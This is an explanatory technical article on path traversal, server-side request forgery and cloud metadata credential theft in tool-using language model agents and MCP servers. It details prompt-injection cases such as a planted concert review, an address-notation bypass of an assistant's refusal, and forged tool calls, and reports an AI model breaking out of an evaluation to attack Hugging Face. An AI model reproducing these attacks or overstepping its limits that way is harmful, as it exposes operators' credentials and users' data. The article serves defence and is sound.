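# Path traversal and cloud metadata requests in tool-using language model agents

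## What are path traversal, server-side request forgery and cloud metadata services?

Path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF) are two classes of software flaw. A program with a path traversal flaw opens a file outside the folder its developer intended, because somebody else supplied the file's path. A program with an SSRF flaw sends a network request to a destination its operator did not intend, because somebody else supplied the address. Both flaws are older than language models. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has listed path traversal since 2006, as *CWE-22*, and SSRF since 2013, as *CWE-918*. They now affect language model agents because agents act through tools, and two of the most common tools read files and fetch URLs. A cloud metadata service is a normal part of a rented cloud machine that gives programs on the machine their settings and often their credentials,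 so an unwanted request that reaches it can expose those credentials.

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with ordinary software, called the harness, which checks and carries out the actions the model requests. Each request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments.

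Suppose a user wants a summary of Monday's meeting notes, and the agent's working directory is /home/agent/project. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies its arguments. The model responds with a block that names a tool, such as read_file, and gives the path notes/monday.txt as its argument. No file has been opened yet. The harness extracts the path, appends it to the working directory and asks the operating system to open /home/agent/project/notes/monday.txt. The operating system checks whether the account running the harness has permission to read the file. It has no information about the user, the model or which folder the developer wanted the agent to stay in. If the account has permission, the harness receives the file's contents and sends the model a new request containing the whole conversation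 so far and the result. The notes are now in the model's context, the text from which it generates its next output, which may be another tool call or an answer for the user.

A URL fetch reaches the harness in the same way, but its argument is a web address, perhaps of a news article. The fetching code splits the address into a scheme (usually https), a host name and a path on that host. It looks up the host name in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, and gets back a numerical address. The operating system connects to that address, the remote machine returns a page, and the page's text enters the context just as the meeting notes did. URL fetches are usually checked even less than file access. A program can connect to any address its machine has a route to, unless somebody has set up a rule against it.

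The network a request comes from depends on whose machine runs the tool. Anthropic runs its web fetch tool on its own servers, so those requests come from Anthropic's network. But Anthropic says the great majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define themselves. The code for these tools runs wherever the developer put it, such as on a laptop, in an office or on a rented cloud machine, and its requests start inside the developer's network. The model receives the tool's schema and results but never its code, so it cannot directly check whether the code restricts the path or the URL.

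Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The application around the model, called the "host" in the documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026), requests a list of the server's tools and makes their descriptions and schemas available to the model. It then intercepts each tool call, routes it to the right server and returns the result to the model. Servers can run locally or remotely. The standard example of a filesystem server runs on the user's own computer, while the company Sentry runs its MCP server on its own platform. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard fixes the format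 of a call but leaves most of the safety to whoever writes the server. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in these servers, points out that the protocol enforces no privilege boundaries and that servers often run with direct access to local files, processes and the network. A tool's schema gives little protection if it only requires a file path to be a string, because it will then accept the path of any file on the machine.

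### Paths that lead out of a folder

Operating systems arrange files in a tree of directories, or folders. On Linux and macOS, the tree has a single root, written /. An absolute path, such as /home/agent/project/notes/monday.txt, gives the whole route from the root. A relative path, such as notes/monday.txt, starts from the program's current working directory.

Two dots in a path stand for the parent directory, the directory that contains the current one. From /home/agent/project, the relative path ../photos/cat.jpg refers to /home/agent/photos/cat.jpg, which is outside the project folder. Programmers often use the two dots, mostly to refer to a neighbouring folder without writing its full path, and operating systems routinely resolve them.

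A developer might wrongly assume that any path joined to the starting folder stays inside it. If a harness joins the path above to /home/agent/project, the result is /home/agent/project/../photos/cat.jpg. A check that looks only at the start of this path would pass it, because it begins with the right folder. But when the operating system opens the file, the two dots cancel out "project", so it opens /home/agent/photos/cat.jpg.

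MITRE defines path traversal as a weakness in which a program uses outside input to build a pathname that should identify something beneath a restricted directory, but fails to neutralise special elements that can make the pathname resolve to somewhere else. Its catalogue entry gives the example of a social network that stores each user's profile as a file in one folder. The code takes a user name from the web request and appends it to the folder's name, so "alice" opens Alice's profile. If the user name is instead a series of "../" sequences followed by the location of the system's password file, the code opens that file and prints it on the page.

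That is relative path traversal. Absolute path traversal needs no dots, because the outsider supplies a full path from the root and the program accepts it. For agents' tools, Sun and colleagues describe the flaw as a path argument that the code does not canonicalize, or reduce to its one standard form. An outsider can exploit a tool that reads files to obtain passwords or keys, or one that writes files to execute code by overwriting a program that the machine will later run.

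Path traversal can also come from input that doesn't look like a path. In one of MITRE's examples, a tool for managing language models received a digest, a kind of checksum with a fixed format, from an untrusted model registry. The tool did not check that the value had the right format, which allowed relative path traversal. To catch this, its developers would have had to think of a checksum as a possible path.

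### Addresses that outsiders cannot reach

Like folders, parts of a network can be restricted. Internet standards reserve several ranges of numerical addresses for local use, and the machine that a connection to one of these addresses reaches depends on where the connection starts.

| Kind of address | Range (IPv4) | Where a connection leads |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0 to 127.255.255.255 | Back to the machine that opened it, which also goes by the name localhost |
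| Private | 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255; 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255; 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255 | To another machine on the same internal network |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0 to 169.254.255.255 | To something on the same network link; routers do not pass the traffic on |

Say a company keeps its payroll database at 10.0.0.5. A stranger at home who tries to connect to 10.0.0.5 will reach some device on the home network, or nothing at all, because routers on the public internet do not carry traffic to private addresses. A firewall at the edge of the company's network also normally drops unsolicited connections. The company's own web server faces neither obstacle because it is on the same internal network, and it may well need the database. Internal services often have weak passwords or none, since the people who set them up relied on the network's edge to keep strangers out.

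Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an attacker reach internal systems through a web server. MITRE defines it as a weakness in which a web server receives a URL from an upstream component and retrieves its contents without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. MITRE's example is a three-line PHP program that fetches a URL supplied by a visitor and displays the result. A visitor can give it the address of an internal administration panel, a service on localhost or a cloud metadata service. The firewall does not stop these requests because they come from the server itself. A visitor can also use the server to find out which machines and ports on the internal network respond. Some fetching code also accepts file:// URLs, which refer to files on the server's own disk.

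When an agent uses a tool, the tool's code makes the request. *Otto Support*, an account of SSRF in MCP servers by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes the usual pattern, in which a tool accepts a URL, the MCP server requests it, and the server returns the content to the caller. If nothing checks the destination, the caller can send the request to anything the server can reach over the network. The server may run on a developer's laptop, in which case the request can reach test databases and local control panels on the laptop's loopback address.

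The phrase "expected destination" is harder to apply to an agent than to MITRE's example. A program that downloads exchange rates has one or two expected destinations, which its developer can list. A general web-fetching tool has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. A sensible rule for such a tool is to treat any public page as expected and any internal address as unexpected, unless the operator has deliberately allowed it. The code then has to check whether each requested address is public or internal.

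### The metadata service and its credentials

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, called instances, through its EC2 service. A program on an instance can get facts about the machine as plain text by sending an ordinary web request to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The address is link-local and, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*, valid only from the instance.

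Cloud machines need a metadata service because they usually start as copies of a disk image. An operator may launch fifty machines from one image, which doesn't record each machine's identity, network address or task. The image can include the service's fixed address, which every machine can use to look up its own details. AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* gives the example of a company that runs web servers for small businesses. All of the servers use the same image, and each reads from its launch data the name of the storage area that holds its customer's content. Programs also use the service for simpler tasks, such as looking up the machine's local address before connecting to another application.

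The service does not authenticate whoever sends the request. AWS warns that potentially any software on the instance can view the metadata, and advises customers to keep passwords and long-lived keys out of the launch data. (A newer version of the service requires a program to obtain a session token before it can query anything.)

AWS designed the metadata service to return credentials. A program that uses cloud storage or a cloud database has to sign its requests with keys. An operator could copy keys onto every machine and replace them whenever they change, but AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* calls it challenging to do this securely, especially for machines that AWS creates on the customer's behalf. Instead, the operator can attach a role to the machine. A role is an identity in the cloud account with its own list of permitted actions and resources, and programs on the machine act with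 its permissions. When the program is an agent or one of its tools, this identity is its execution role. A machine can have only one attached role at a time, so a backup script and an agent's URL tool on the same machine can obtain the same credentials from the metadata service, regardless of which permissions each one needs.

These temporary credentials consist of an access key, a secret key and a token, along with an expiry time. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. AWS's programming libraries fetch them automatically, so a developer can depend on the metadata service without ever writing a request to it. Anyone who copies the two keys and the token can generally use the role's permissions from another machine until the credentials expire. In 2019, an intruder used credentials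 from a metadata service to access data stored by the bank Capital One. AWS cautions customers about services that make web requests on their behalf, such as proxies, HTML validators and certain XML processors, and the same caution applies to an agent's URL tool.

Other providers have similar services. Google's metadata server uses the same numerical address, and according to Slezak's *Metadata in Google Cloud Instances*, it returns data including project identifiers, service accounts and those accounts' tokens. Customers are responsible for sandboxing (walling off) any process that should not have access, according to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*.

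### Text that becomes an address

Path traversal and server-side request forgery work in the same way, the first on files and the second on network services. One party supplies text, and a program with more privileges uses it as an address and opens whatever is there. Later checks do not catch this because the operating system checks the program's account, which is allowed to read the file, and the internal service receives a connection from a machine that belongs on the network.

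A single argument can sometimes give access to both local files and a metadata service. Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server has a tool that converts documents to Markdown, a simple text format, and takes the document's address as its argument. In January 2026 researchers found that the tool placed no restriction on that address. Bishop Fox reports that, on an EC2 instance, the metadata service's address could yield the credentials of the machine's role, and an address beginning with file:// gave access to local files. The server was a confused deputy, a program that lends its own authority to someone who lacks it. With an agent, that someone can be the user or whoever wrote a web page or document that the agent reads. In prompt injection, text that the agent reads as data steers it as an instruction.

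## Why are agents that read files or fetch URLs exposed?

A tool that reads files or fetches URLs can become a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the term to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could write a debugging report to any file the user named. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so it could record usage statistics, and that folder held the billing records too. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the report, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the folder, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

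According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to write to other folders and the billing file was not the only sensitive file. The system folder also did not yet have its name when the programmers wrote the code, which was correct until Tymshare granted the extra permission.

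An agent's file tool can gain authority when it is moved to another machine, even if its code stays the same. For example, a developer writes the tool on a laptop, where it can open only the developer's own files. A colleague later installs it on a cloud machine that holds customers' documents and has an execution role attached. The tool now has authority that the agent's users lack.

### How an agent differs from a web application

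To exploit path traversal or SSRF in a web application, an attacker needs to control a parameter, such as a form field, that reaches the code that opens the file or connection. Developers can list the parameters in a public request and trace where each one goes. In an agent, the model writes the path or URL after reading its context, which may include web pages, emails and the results of other tools. Any of that text can affect the path or URL, even if its author has never sent the application a request.

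In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) studied this with a concert-ticket site they built, called TicketOracle. Its chat assistant had one tool, which fetched any URL the model supplied. An administrative interface on the same machine accepted only loopback connections, so outsiders could not reach it directly. They could only send chat messages and post text, such as concert reviews. No public form asked for a URL to fetch, but either kind of input could still lead to the administrative interface, because the assistant's requests came from the machine itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually lets an attacker influence code that was already unsafe, rather than creating the underlying flaw.

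In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries largely solved this problem by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly.

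That assumption is right for estimating the damage, but it overstates an attacker's control. A web application usually passes along a parameter as the attacker typed it, while a model may ignore the planted text or refuse to act on it.

The model often has little information to judge a tool argument by. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. About 15% of the tools gave access to the web and 6% to files. Only 7% of all the descriptions mentioned any security restriction, while 65% stated just the tool's basic function. For example, one tool in the Markdownify server had the description "Convert a webpage to markdown". Before it was fixed, its code checked only that the URL was not empty.

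### Where a dangerous argument comes from

The simplest source of an attack is a hostile user. A hosted assistant runs on a machine that can reach things the user cannot, whereas someone running an agent on their own laptop gains little by asking it for a private file they could open themselves. In TicketOracle's direct attacks, the researchers used chat messages to ask for internal addresses that would reveal which ports were open, return user records or delete a user. In one variant, the internal service deleted the record but returned an empty response, so hiding the tool's output from users would not have prevented the damage.

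Prompt injection lets people who never talk to the agent influence it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian planted a concert review containing a fake system notice that an internal address was now an approved source. When an ordinary user asked what people thought of the concert, the agent read the review, fetched the internal list of users and included their addresses and phone numbers in its answer. Because the answer went to the user, a real attacker would have needed another step to collect the data, such as a second request sending it to their server, but they wouldn't need that step if the injected request deleted something.

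The planted text can also come from a different tool. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, note that results from one MCP server can steer calls to another because the model reads them all in the same context. For example, a web page fetched through one server could lead the model to request a private file through another. In their tests, blocking all data flow between servers cut the success rate of such attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. The models dated from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but many useful tasks still depend on passing data between tools, such as reading a configuration file and then querying the database it names.

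An attacker who controls the user's browser may also be able to forge earlier messages in the conversation, because some applications let the browser supply the history that the harness sends to the model. Researchers found eight chatbot plugins, installed on about 8,000 websites, that did not verify their conversation histories, according to tianpan.co's *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob* (2026). Forged messages made attempts to elicit unintended behaviour three to eight times as effective.

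A forged history can cause an SSRF without misleading the model. One example is CVE-2026-25580, a flaw disclosed in February 2026 in Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents. A message can include an attachment as a URL. With some model providers, the library downloads the attachment itself while preparing the model's input, and it did not check whether the URL led to a public address. A user could therefore submit a message that gave the metadata service's address as an image URL, and the server would request it before the model could refuse.

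The flaw affected only applications that accepted message history from outside users, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026). These included applications using the library's own web chat, its adapters for two common chat interfaces, or a custom interface that accepted such messages. Applications whose developers controlled every URL were unaffected. Exposure also depended on the attachment type, because the library downloaded nearly all types for one of Google's interfaces but only plain-text documents for Anthropic's models. Version 1.56.0 added a check on addresses, but the check was incomplete, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026).

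### Tool calls that no model made

In August 2026 Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws they call CoreBreak, found in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, at the Black Hat security conference. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaws shared a pattern in which software that runs agents acted on data in the form of a tool call, or of an approval for one, without checking that it came from a legitimate step in the conversation. In several cases the model never ran. Each flaw required something different from the attacker.

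| Product | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service | A valid login and the ability to put a tool call in the last message of a request | Run any tool configured for that agent | AWS rejects tool calls written by the caller |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, before version 2.5.0 | The ability to alter or add events in the session history | Forge a person's approval of a tool call | Google checks the approval against the recorded call |
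| The same kit in its optional resumable mode | The ability to put a tool call in a user's message | Run any tool registered with the agent | Google rejects tool calls in users' messages |
| Vercel's harness packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Code already running inside the agent's Linux sandbox, during a session with at least one tool on the host machine | Call the host's tools from inside the sandbox | Vercel requires a one-time authorization tied to a call the model made |

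These conditions limited how serious the flaws were. An anonymous visitor could not call an AgentCore tool, and an attacker first had to get inside Vercel's sandbox, perhaps through a malicious software package. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) also states that a caller could run only the tools configured on the harness. If those included a general URL tool, however, the caller could still choose the address directly, without going through a model that might refuse the request. The advisories do not address whether anyone exploited the flaws before they were fixed.

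One of these paths remained open in Strands Agents, AWS's open-source toolkit for building agents. If the last message in the history contains a tool call, the Python version runs the tool without asking the model. The Hacker News found this shortcut still in the code on August 5, after the maintainers closed a proposed change that would have removed it. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now warns developers to build the history from their own application's records, and gives code for removing trailing tool calls from anything a caller supplies. An application that passes the user's words only as plain text is not exposed to this shortcut, but a developer who restores a saved conversation from a shared store may not realise that a stored message can cause a tool to run.

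Finally, a model may produce a dangerous tool argument with no attacker involved. It can miscount parent directories or guess a path that happens to exist. It can also act on its own initiative, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of an evaluation and attacked a partner, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Once the model could run code there, much of the attack relied on exposed service credentials, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Limits on what a tool can open still apply in these cases, whereas filtering outsiders' text would not help.

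### Which arguments the model should supply

Some tools let the model choose far more than the task requires. In July 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in a Strands tool that stores an agent's memories in Elasticsearch, a search database. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026), the tool's schema let the model supply the database's address and the API key for accessing it. If the model gave an address but no key, the tool took the operator's key from the machine's settings and sent it to that address. An attacker could therefore collect the key by crafting a prompt that made the model give the address of the attacker's server.

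This was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, because the operator supplied the key and someone else could choose where it was sent. It was also an SSRF, but blocking internal addresses would not have stopped it, because the attacker's server could have a public address. AWS fixed the tool in version 0.7.0 of the package and advised operators to replace their keys even if they saw no sign of a leak.

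AWS disclosed two related flaws in the same package over the next few weeks. One was in a general tool for web requests. Operators could restrict a credential to an allowlist of approved destinations, but the model could also set the proxy, an intermediate server that forwards requests. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes how a request to an approved host would pass the check and then travel through an attacker's proxy, which could read the credential. The other flaw was in tools that stored memories for several customers and separated them only by a label called a namespace. The model supplied the label, so a crafted prompt could make the tool read, change or delete another customer's memories, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026).

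The model should supply only what varies with the task. For a memory tool, that means the text to store or the words to search for. The operator should fix the server, the credential and the customer in code, where no prompt can alter them. A developer can test each parameter by asking whether anyone who writes a web page the agent reads should be allowed to choose its value. The database address, the proxy and the namespace all fail this test.

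Hardy himself proposed a stricter remedy, which was to give the compiler capabilities. These are references that both identify a file and authorize access to it, so the compiler would never have to turn a user's text into a file name. A memory tool can work this way if the operator connects it to one particular database, but a general web reader cannot, because someone has to tell it which page to open.

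David C recommends a rule for such tools from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's web page could then fetch only what the stranger could, which excludes the metadata service. The rule is harder to apply to an assistant that answers email, because after reading a stranger's meeting request, the assistant could no longer check the user's calendar.

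### Whether a well-trained model will refuse

A model that recognises an internal address and declines to fetch it may still fetch the same address written another way. The security firm Mindgard found this in The Librarian, an assistant from TheLibrarian.io that manages email, calendars and documents and, in October 2025, had a tool for fetching web pages. Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io's AI Security Is Checked Out, and Their Disclosure Response Is Overdue* reports that the assistant refused a plain request for localhost but accepted the same address in a less familiar notation. The company replaced the tool during the audit. The new tool rejected that notation but checked the address as typed, so Mindgard got past it with ordinary-looking host names that resolved to internal addresses.

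Mindgard used the assistant to reach the metadata service and retrieve the machine's name, region and network settings. It also found a console for controlling processes and the login page of a database administration program, then stopped testing. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) records that the vendor has since fixed the flaws and moved web retrieval to a third-party service. Mindgard attributes the original refusal to the AI but also mentions a "naive restriction" on addresses in the usual notation, so a simple filter in the code may have been partly responsible.

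Better training cannot fully protect an agent that checks only the text of an address. The model checks a host name, but the tool connects to whatever IP address that name resolves to when the tool runs. The owner of the name can change that IP address at any time, so even a model that checks every host name carefully could approve a harmless-looking one that leads to the metadata service.

Even so, refusals can prevent many attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models on TicketOracle in April 2026, making 40 direct attempts on each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never complied. Llama 3.3 complied with all 40 attempts, DeepSeek R1 with 37, Qwen3 Coder with 36, Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 17 and GPT-oss with 13. The refusals did not always match the harm, since Gemini refused every attempt to probe a port but carried out all ten ordinary requests to delete something.

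The two perfect scores are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers did not disguise the addresses or tune their prompts to the models, and they made each set of ten attempts in a single conversation. Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words, which suggests that earlier refusals affected later ones.

The researchers also gave the models a stricter system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that listed the permitted URLs. It stopped every direct attack. When the attack was planted in a review, GPT-oss went from complying five times in ten to never complying, but Llama went from complying six times in ten to complying every time. The review in the stricter test contained new text meant to get around the list, so the stricter prompt may not be the reason Llama complied more often.

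Asking a model to check its own tool calls can help too. Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts against real vulnerable MCP tools and tried them on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a defence, 56.6% of attempts succeeded. When the model had to reconsider each call before the harness ran it, the success rate fell to 2.2%, and adding a description of the tool's specific risk lowered it to 0.04%. With no second check, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw still cut the rate to 9.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model more suspicious in general, which could also lead it to refuse legitimate requests.

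*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant harmful instructions for agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios covered many kinds of harm, so these rates are not specific to path traversal or SSRF. Newer models may do better or worse, and the organisers have held further rounds, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

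A low attack success rate gives less protection when an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the same rate, a planted web page that 10,000 agents read would succeed about 50 times. Refusals help because they stop many crude attacks and make the rest harder. But a developer should not rely on them to protect a credential that a single request can expose, and they do nothing when a forged tool call bypasses the model. The harness can check every call, including forged ones, and can check the actual file or IP address that the tool is about to open.

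## How does a file path escape the directory an agent is allowed to use?

A file tool can keep an agent inside one directory by working out which file a path leads to before opening it. Many tools only compare the text of the path with the directory's name, and a path can pass that comparison while leading outside the directory.

### The steps of a sound check

Suppose an agent may use only /home/agent/project, its base directory, and the model supplies the path notes/monday.txt. A sound check has five steps:

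1. Join the path to the base directory, which gives /home/agent/project/notes/monday.txt.
2. Canonicalize the result, which removes any two-dot components.
3. Resolve symbolic links. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that holds another path, and a program that opens the link gets whatever is at that other path.
4. Compare the result with the base directory one component at a time. A component is a single name between slashes, such as "agent" or "project".
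5. Open the same file that the check examined.

The safe_join function in the MCP project's Python development kit carries out the first four steps. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, it first rejects absolute paths, because Python silently discards the base directory when joining an absolute path to it. The function then joins and resolves the path, and raises an error if the result is outside the base directory.

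Code should canonicalize a path and resolve its links together, because a link can change which directory `..` refers to. Suppose `/home/agent/project/shared` is a link to `/srv/team/files`. When an agent in the project folder opens `shared/../plan.txt`, Linux follows the link before it applies the `..`, so it opens `/srv/team/plan.txt`. A check based only on the path's text would place the file in the project folder.

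CPT_Penner (2026), in *54yyyu code-mcp Path Traversal*, reported that an MCP server called code-mcp did not canonicalize paths before checking them. The server made each path absolute but left any `..` in place, then checked whether the project folder was among the path's parents. A path that entered the project folder and then left it through `..` still had that folder among its parents, so it passed the check. File operations could then read or write outside the project. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-7811* (2026) in May with a severity of 5.5 out of 10. The project had not responded to the report by then.

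Searching the path for two dots is a poor substitute because it rejects harmless names such as v1.0..v2.0 and cannot detect a link. The MCP kit has a more careful text check. It keeps a count, adding one for each folder the path enters and subtracting one for each two-dot component, and rejects the path if the count falls below zero. The kit runs its text checks after decoding the address, so writing the dots as web character codes does not hide them. Still, Model Context Protocol's *URI templates* directs developers to use safe_join for file access, because a text check does not take the base directory into account.

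Sun and colleagues note that confining paths to a directory works only if the check comes after all transformations of the path. If a tool checks a path and then decodes it, expands an abbreviation in it or appends something to it, the tool may open a file whose path it never checked.

### Neighbouring folders with similar names

In March 2025, Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate found two flaws in the reference filesystem server that Anthropic maintained for MCP. The server lets an agent read, write and list files, but only in directories that the operator names when starting it. In Beber's test, the permitted directory was /private/tmp/allow_dir.

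The server checked whether the requested path started with the text of the permitted path. The path /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials passes this check even though it is a separate folder next to the permitted one, so the server let the agent list the folder and read its files.

| Requested path | Starts with the permitted text? | Inside the permitted folder? |
|---|---|---|
| /private/tmp/allow_dir/report.txt | Yes | Yes |
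| /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials/keys.txt | Yes | No |
| /private/tmp/photos/cat.jpg | No | No |

Comparing whole path components avoids the error, because "allow_dir" and "allow_dir_sensitive_credentials" are different names. Adding a trailing slash to the permitted path before comparing the text has the same effect. The server's maintainers did this in July 2025, according to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*.

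This flaw, CVE-2025-53110, gave access only to folders whose names began with the permitted folder's name, but people often name related folders this way, such as "project" and "project-backup". An attacker could also use the server to create a folder with a matching name, which helped in exploiting the server's other flaw.

Nine months after the repair, the same mistake turned up in a memory tool in Anthropic's TypeScript development kit. The tool saves an agent's notes in a local folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026) reports that it compared paths as text without a slash at the end of the folder's path, so a model steered by prompt injection could read and write in a neighbouring folder. Anthropic fixed the mistake in version 0.81.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34451*. Developers don't have to remember the slash if they use a library function that compares path components, as safe_join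 does.

### Links that lead out of the folder

The filesystem server's other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved symbolic links. The server resolved links and correctly raised an error when one led outside the permitted folder. But the code that handled this error was written for cases where an agent creates a new file. A file that doesn't exist yet can't be resolved, so the handler checked only whether its parent folder was permitted.

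The handler treated the forbidden link the same way. It checked the folder containing the link, found that the folder was permitted, and approved the original path. The server then opened that path and followed the link to the forbidden file.

Beber demonstrated this with a link to /etc/sudoers, the file that controls who may run commands as an administrator. He put the link in a folder called allow_dir_evil, which the server accepted because of the prefix error. A link inside allow_dir would have worked too, so fixing the prefix error alone would not have prevented the escape.

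Somebody has to create the symbolic link, and the server's own tools, as Cymulate describes them, handle only ordinary files and folders. In the demonstration, a user with few privileges created the link from a terminal, and the server followed it while running for a user with more privileges. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10, a score that assumes a remote attacker with no account on the machine. That assumption doesn't fit the demonstration well, since the attacker already had an account, but it could fit an attack on an agent that unpacks files from strangers. According to The Go Blog, published by the developers of the Go programming language, an archive can contain a symbolic link followed by a file whose path goes through that link.

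To handle new files safely, the code can resolve the nearest parent folder that exists, add the remaining names and compare the result with the base directory. It also has to check whether the last name in the path is a link to a file that doesn't exist yet. Resolving such a link fails just as it would for a new file, but writing through it creates a file wherever the link points. The code should treat a path as a new file only when resolving it failed because the file does not exist.

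Anthropic acknowledged Beber's report on May 1, 2025 and released the fixed version, 2025.7.1, on July 1. During the tests, Claude wrote that it had accessed a folder missing from its list of allowed directories and that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after the server had carried out the request.

### Refusals that look like missing files

Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, has an MCP server that gives coding assistants Mastra's documentation. Liran Tal found that versions up to 0.13.18 could detect a path traversal, log it and then use the path anyway. Node.js Security's *A Directory Traversal Vulnerability I found in Mastra AI Frameworks MCP Server* explains how this happened.

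The function that read a document checked whether its path was inside the documentation folder. If it wasn't, the function logged a traversal attempt and returned a result meaning "not found", the same result it returned for a misspelled document name. In both cases, the calling code then passed the path to another function, which looked for nearby folders to suggest but did not check whether the path was allowed. In Tal's demonstration, a malicious prompt caused the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the user's home directory.

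The listing revealed names but not file contents, so the flaw was less serious than those in the filesystem server. Names can still help an attacker, for example by showing which cloud tools someone uses and where their keys are likely to be.

Both servers correctly refused the path, but their code then treated the refusal as a missing file. Tal recommended stopping whenever the first function fails, and also checking the path in the function that makes suggestions. Stopping on every failure would remove suggestions for misspelled paths. A developer can keep those suggestions by giving refusals a different result from missing files, and having the calling code return a refusal immediately. Mastra's original check also had the prefix error, since it compared only the start of the path's text.

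### A file that changes after the check

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the harness opens the file. Suppose the harness checks reports/summary.txt and finds that it is inside the base directory. Before the harness opens the file, another program replaces the reports folder with a link to a folder outside the base directory. The same path now leads to a different file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

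An attacker must be able to change files in the directory while the agent is working. Another user of a shared machine or a malicious package the agent has just installed may be able to do this. The gap between checking a path and opening it may last only a fraction of a millisecond, but a program can swap a folder and a link back and forth until one attempt succeeds. The risk is much smaller on a laptop where nothing hostile is running.

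Some code makes the gap between checking a path and using it unnecessarily easy to exploit. In Anthropic's Python development kit, one version of the memory tool resolved each path and checked the result, but then returned the original, unresolved path for the file operation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34452* (2026) records that a local attacker who could write to the memory folder could change a link's destination between the check and the file operation. The flaw affected only the asynchronous version of the tool, which lets a program do other work while it waits.

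Returning the resolved path is better, because changing the original link then has no effect. The protection is still incomplete, because someone can replace a real folder in the resolved path with a link. The safe_join function returns a resolved path, and Model Context Protocol warns that its link check is valid only at the moment it runs.

The July 2025 release of the filesystem server also made writing files safer. For a new file, the server uses exclusive creation, which fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. For an existing file, it writes the new contents to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one. If an attacker has put a link there in the meantime, the rename replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged. SEI's *FIO45-C. Avoid TOCTOU race conditions while accessing files*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University, also recommends exclusive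 creation over checking for a file and then opening it again to write. But neither method protects against a link that replaces one of the parent folders.

The most reliable solution is to have the operating system enforce the boundary while it opens the file. On Linux, a program can open the base directory and then ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a path beneath it. With the RESOLVE_BENEATH setting, the kernel refuses if any part of the path leads out of that directory. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, such settings are mainly for trusted programs that handle untrusted paths, and a harness fits that description. Go has offered a similar feature, os.Root, since version 1.24.

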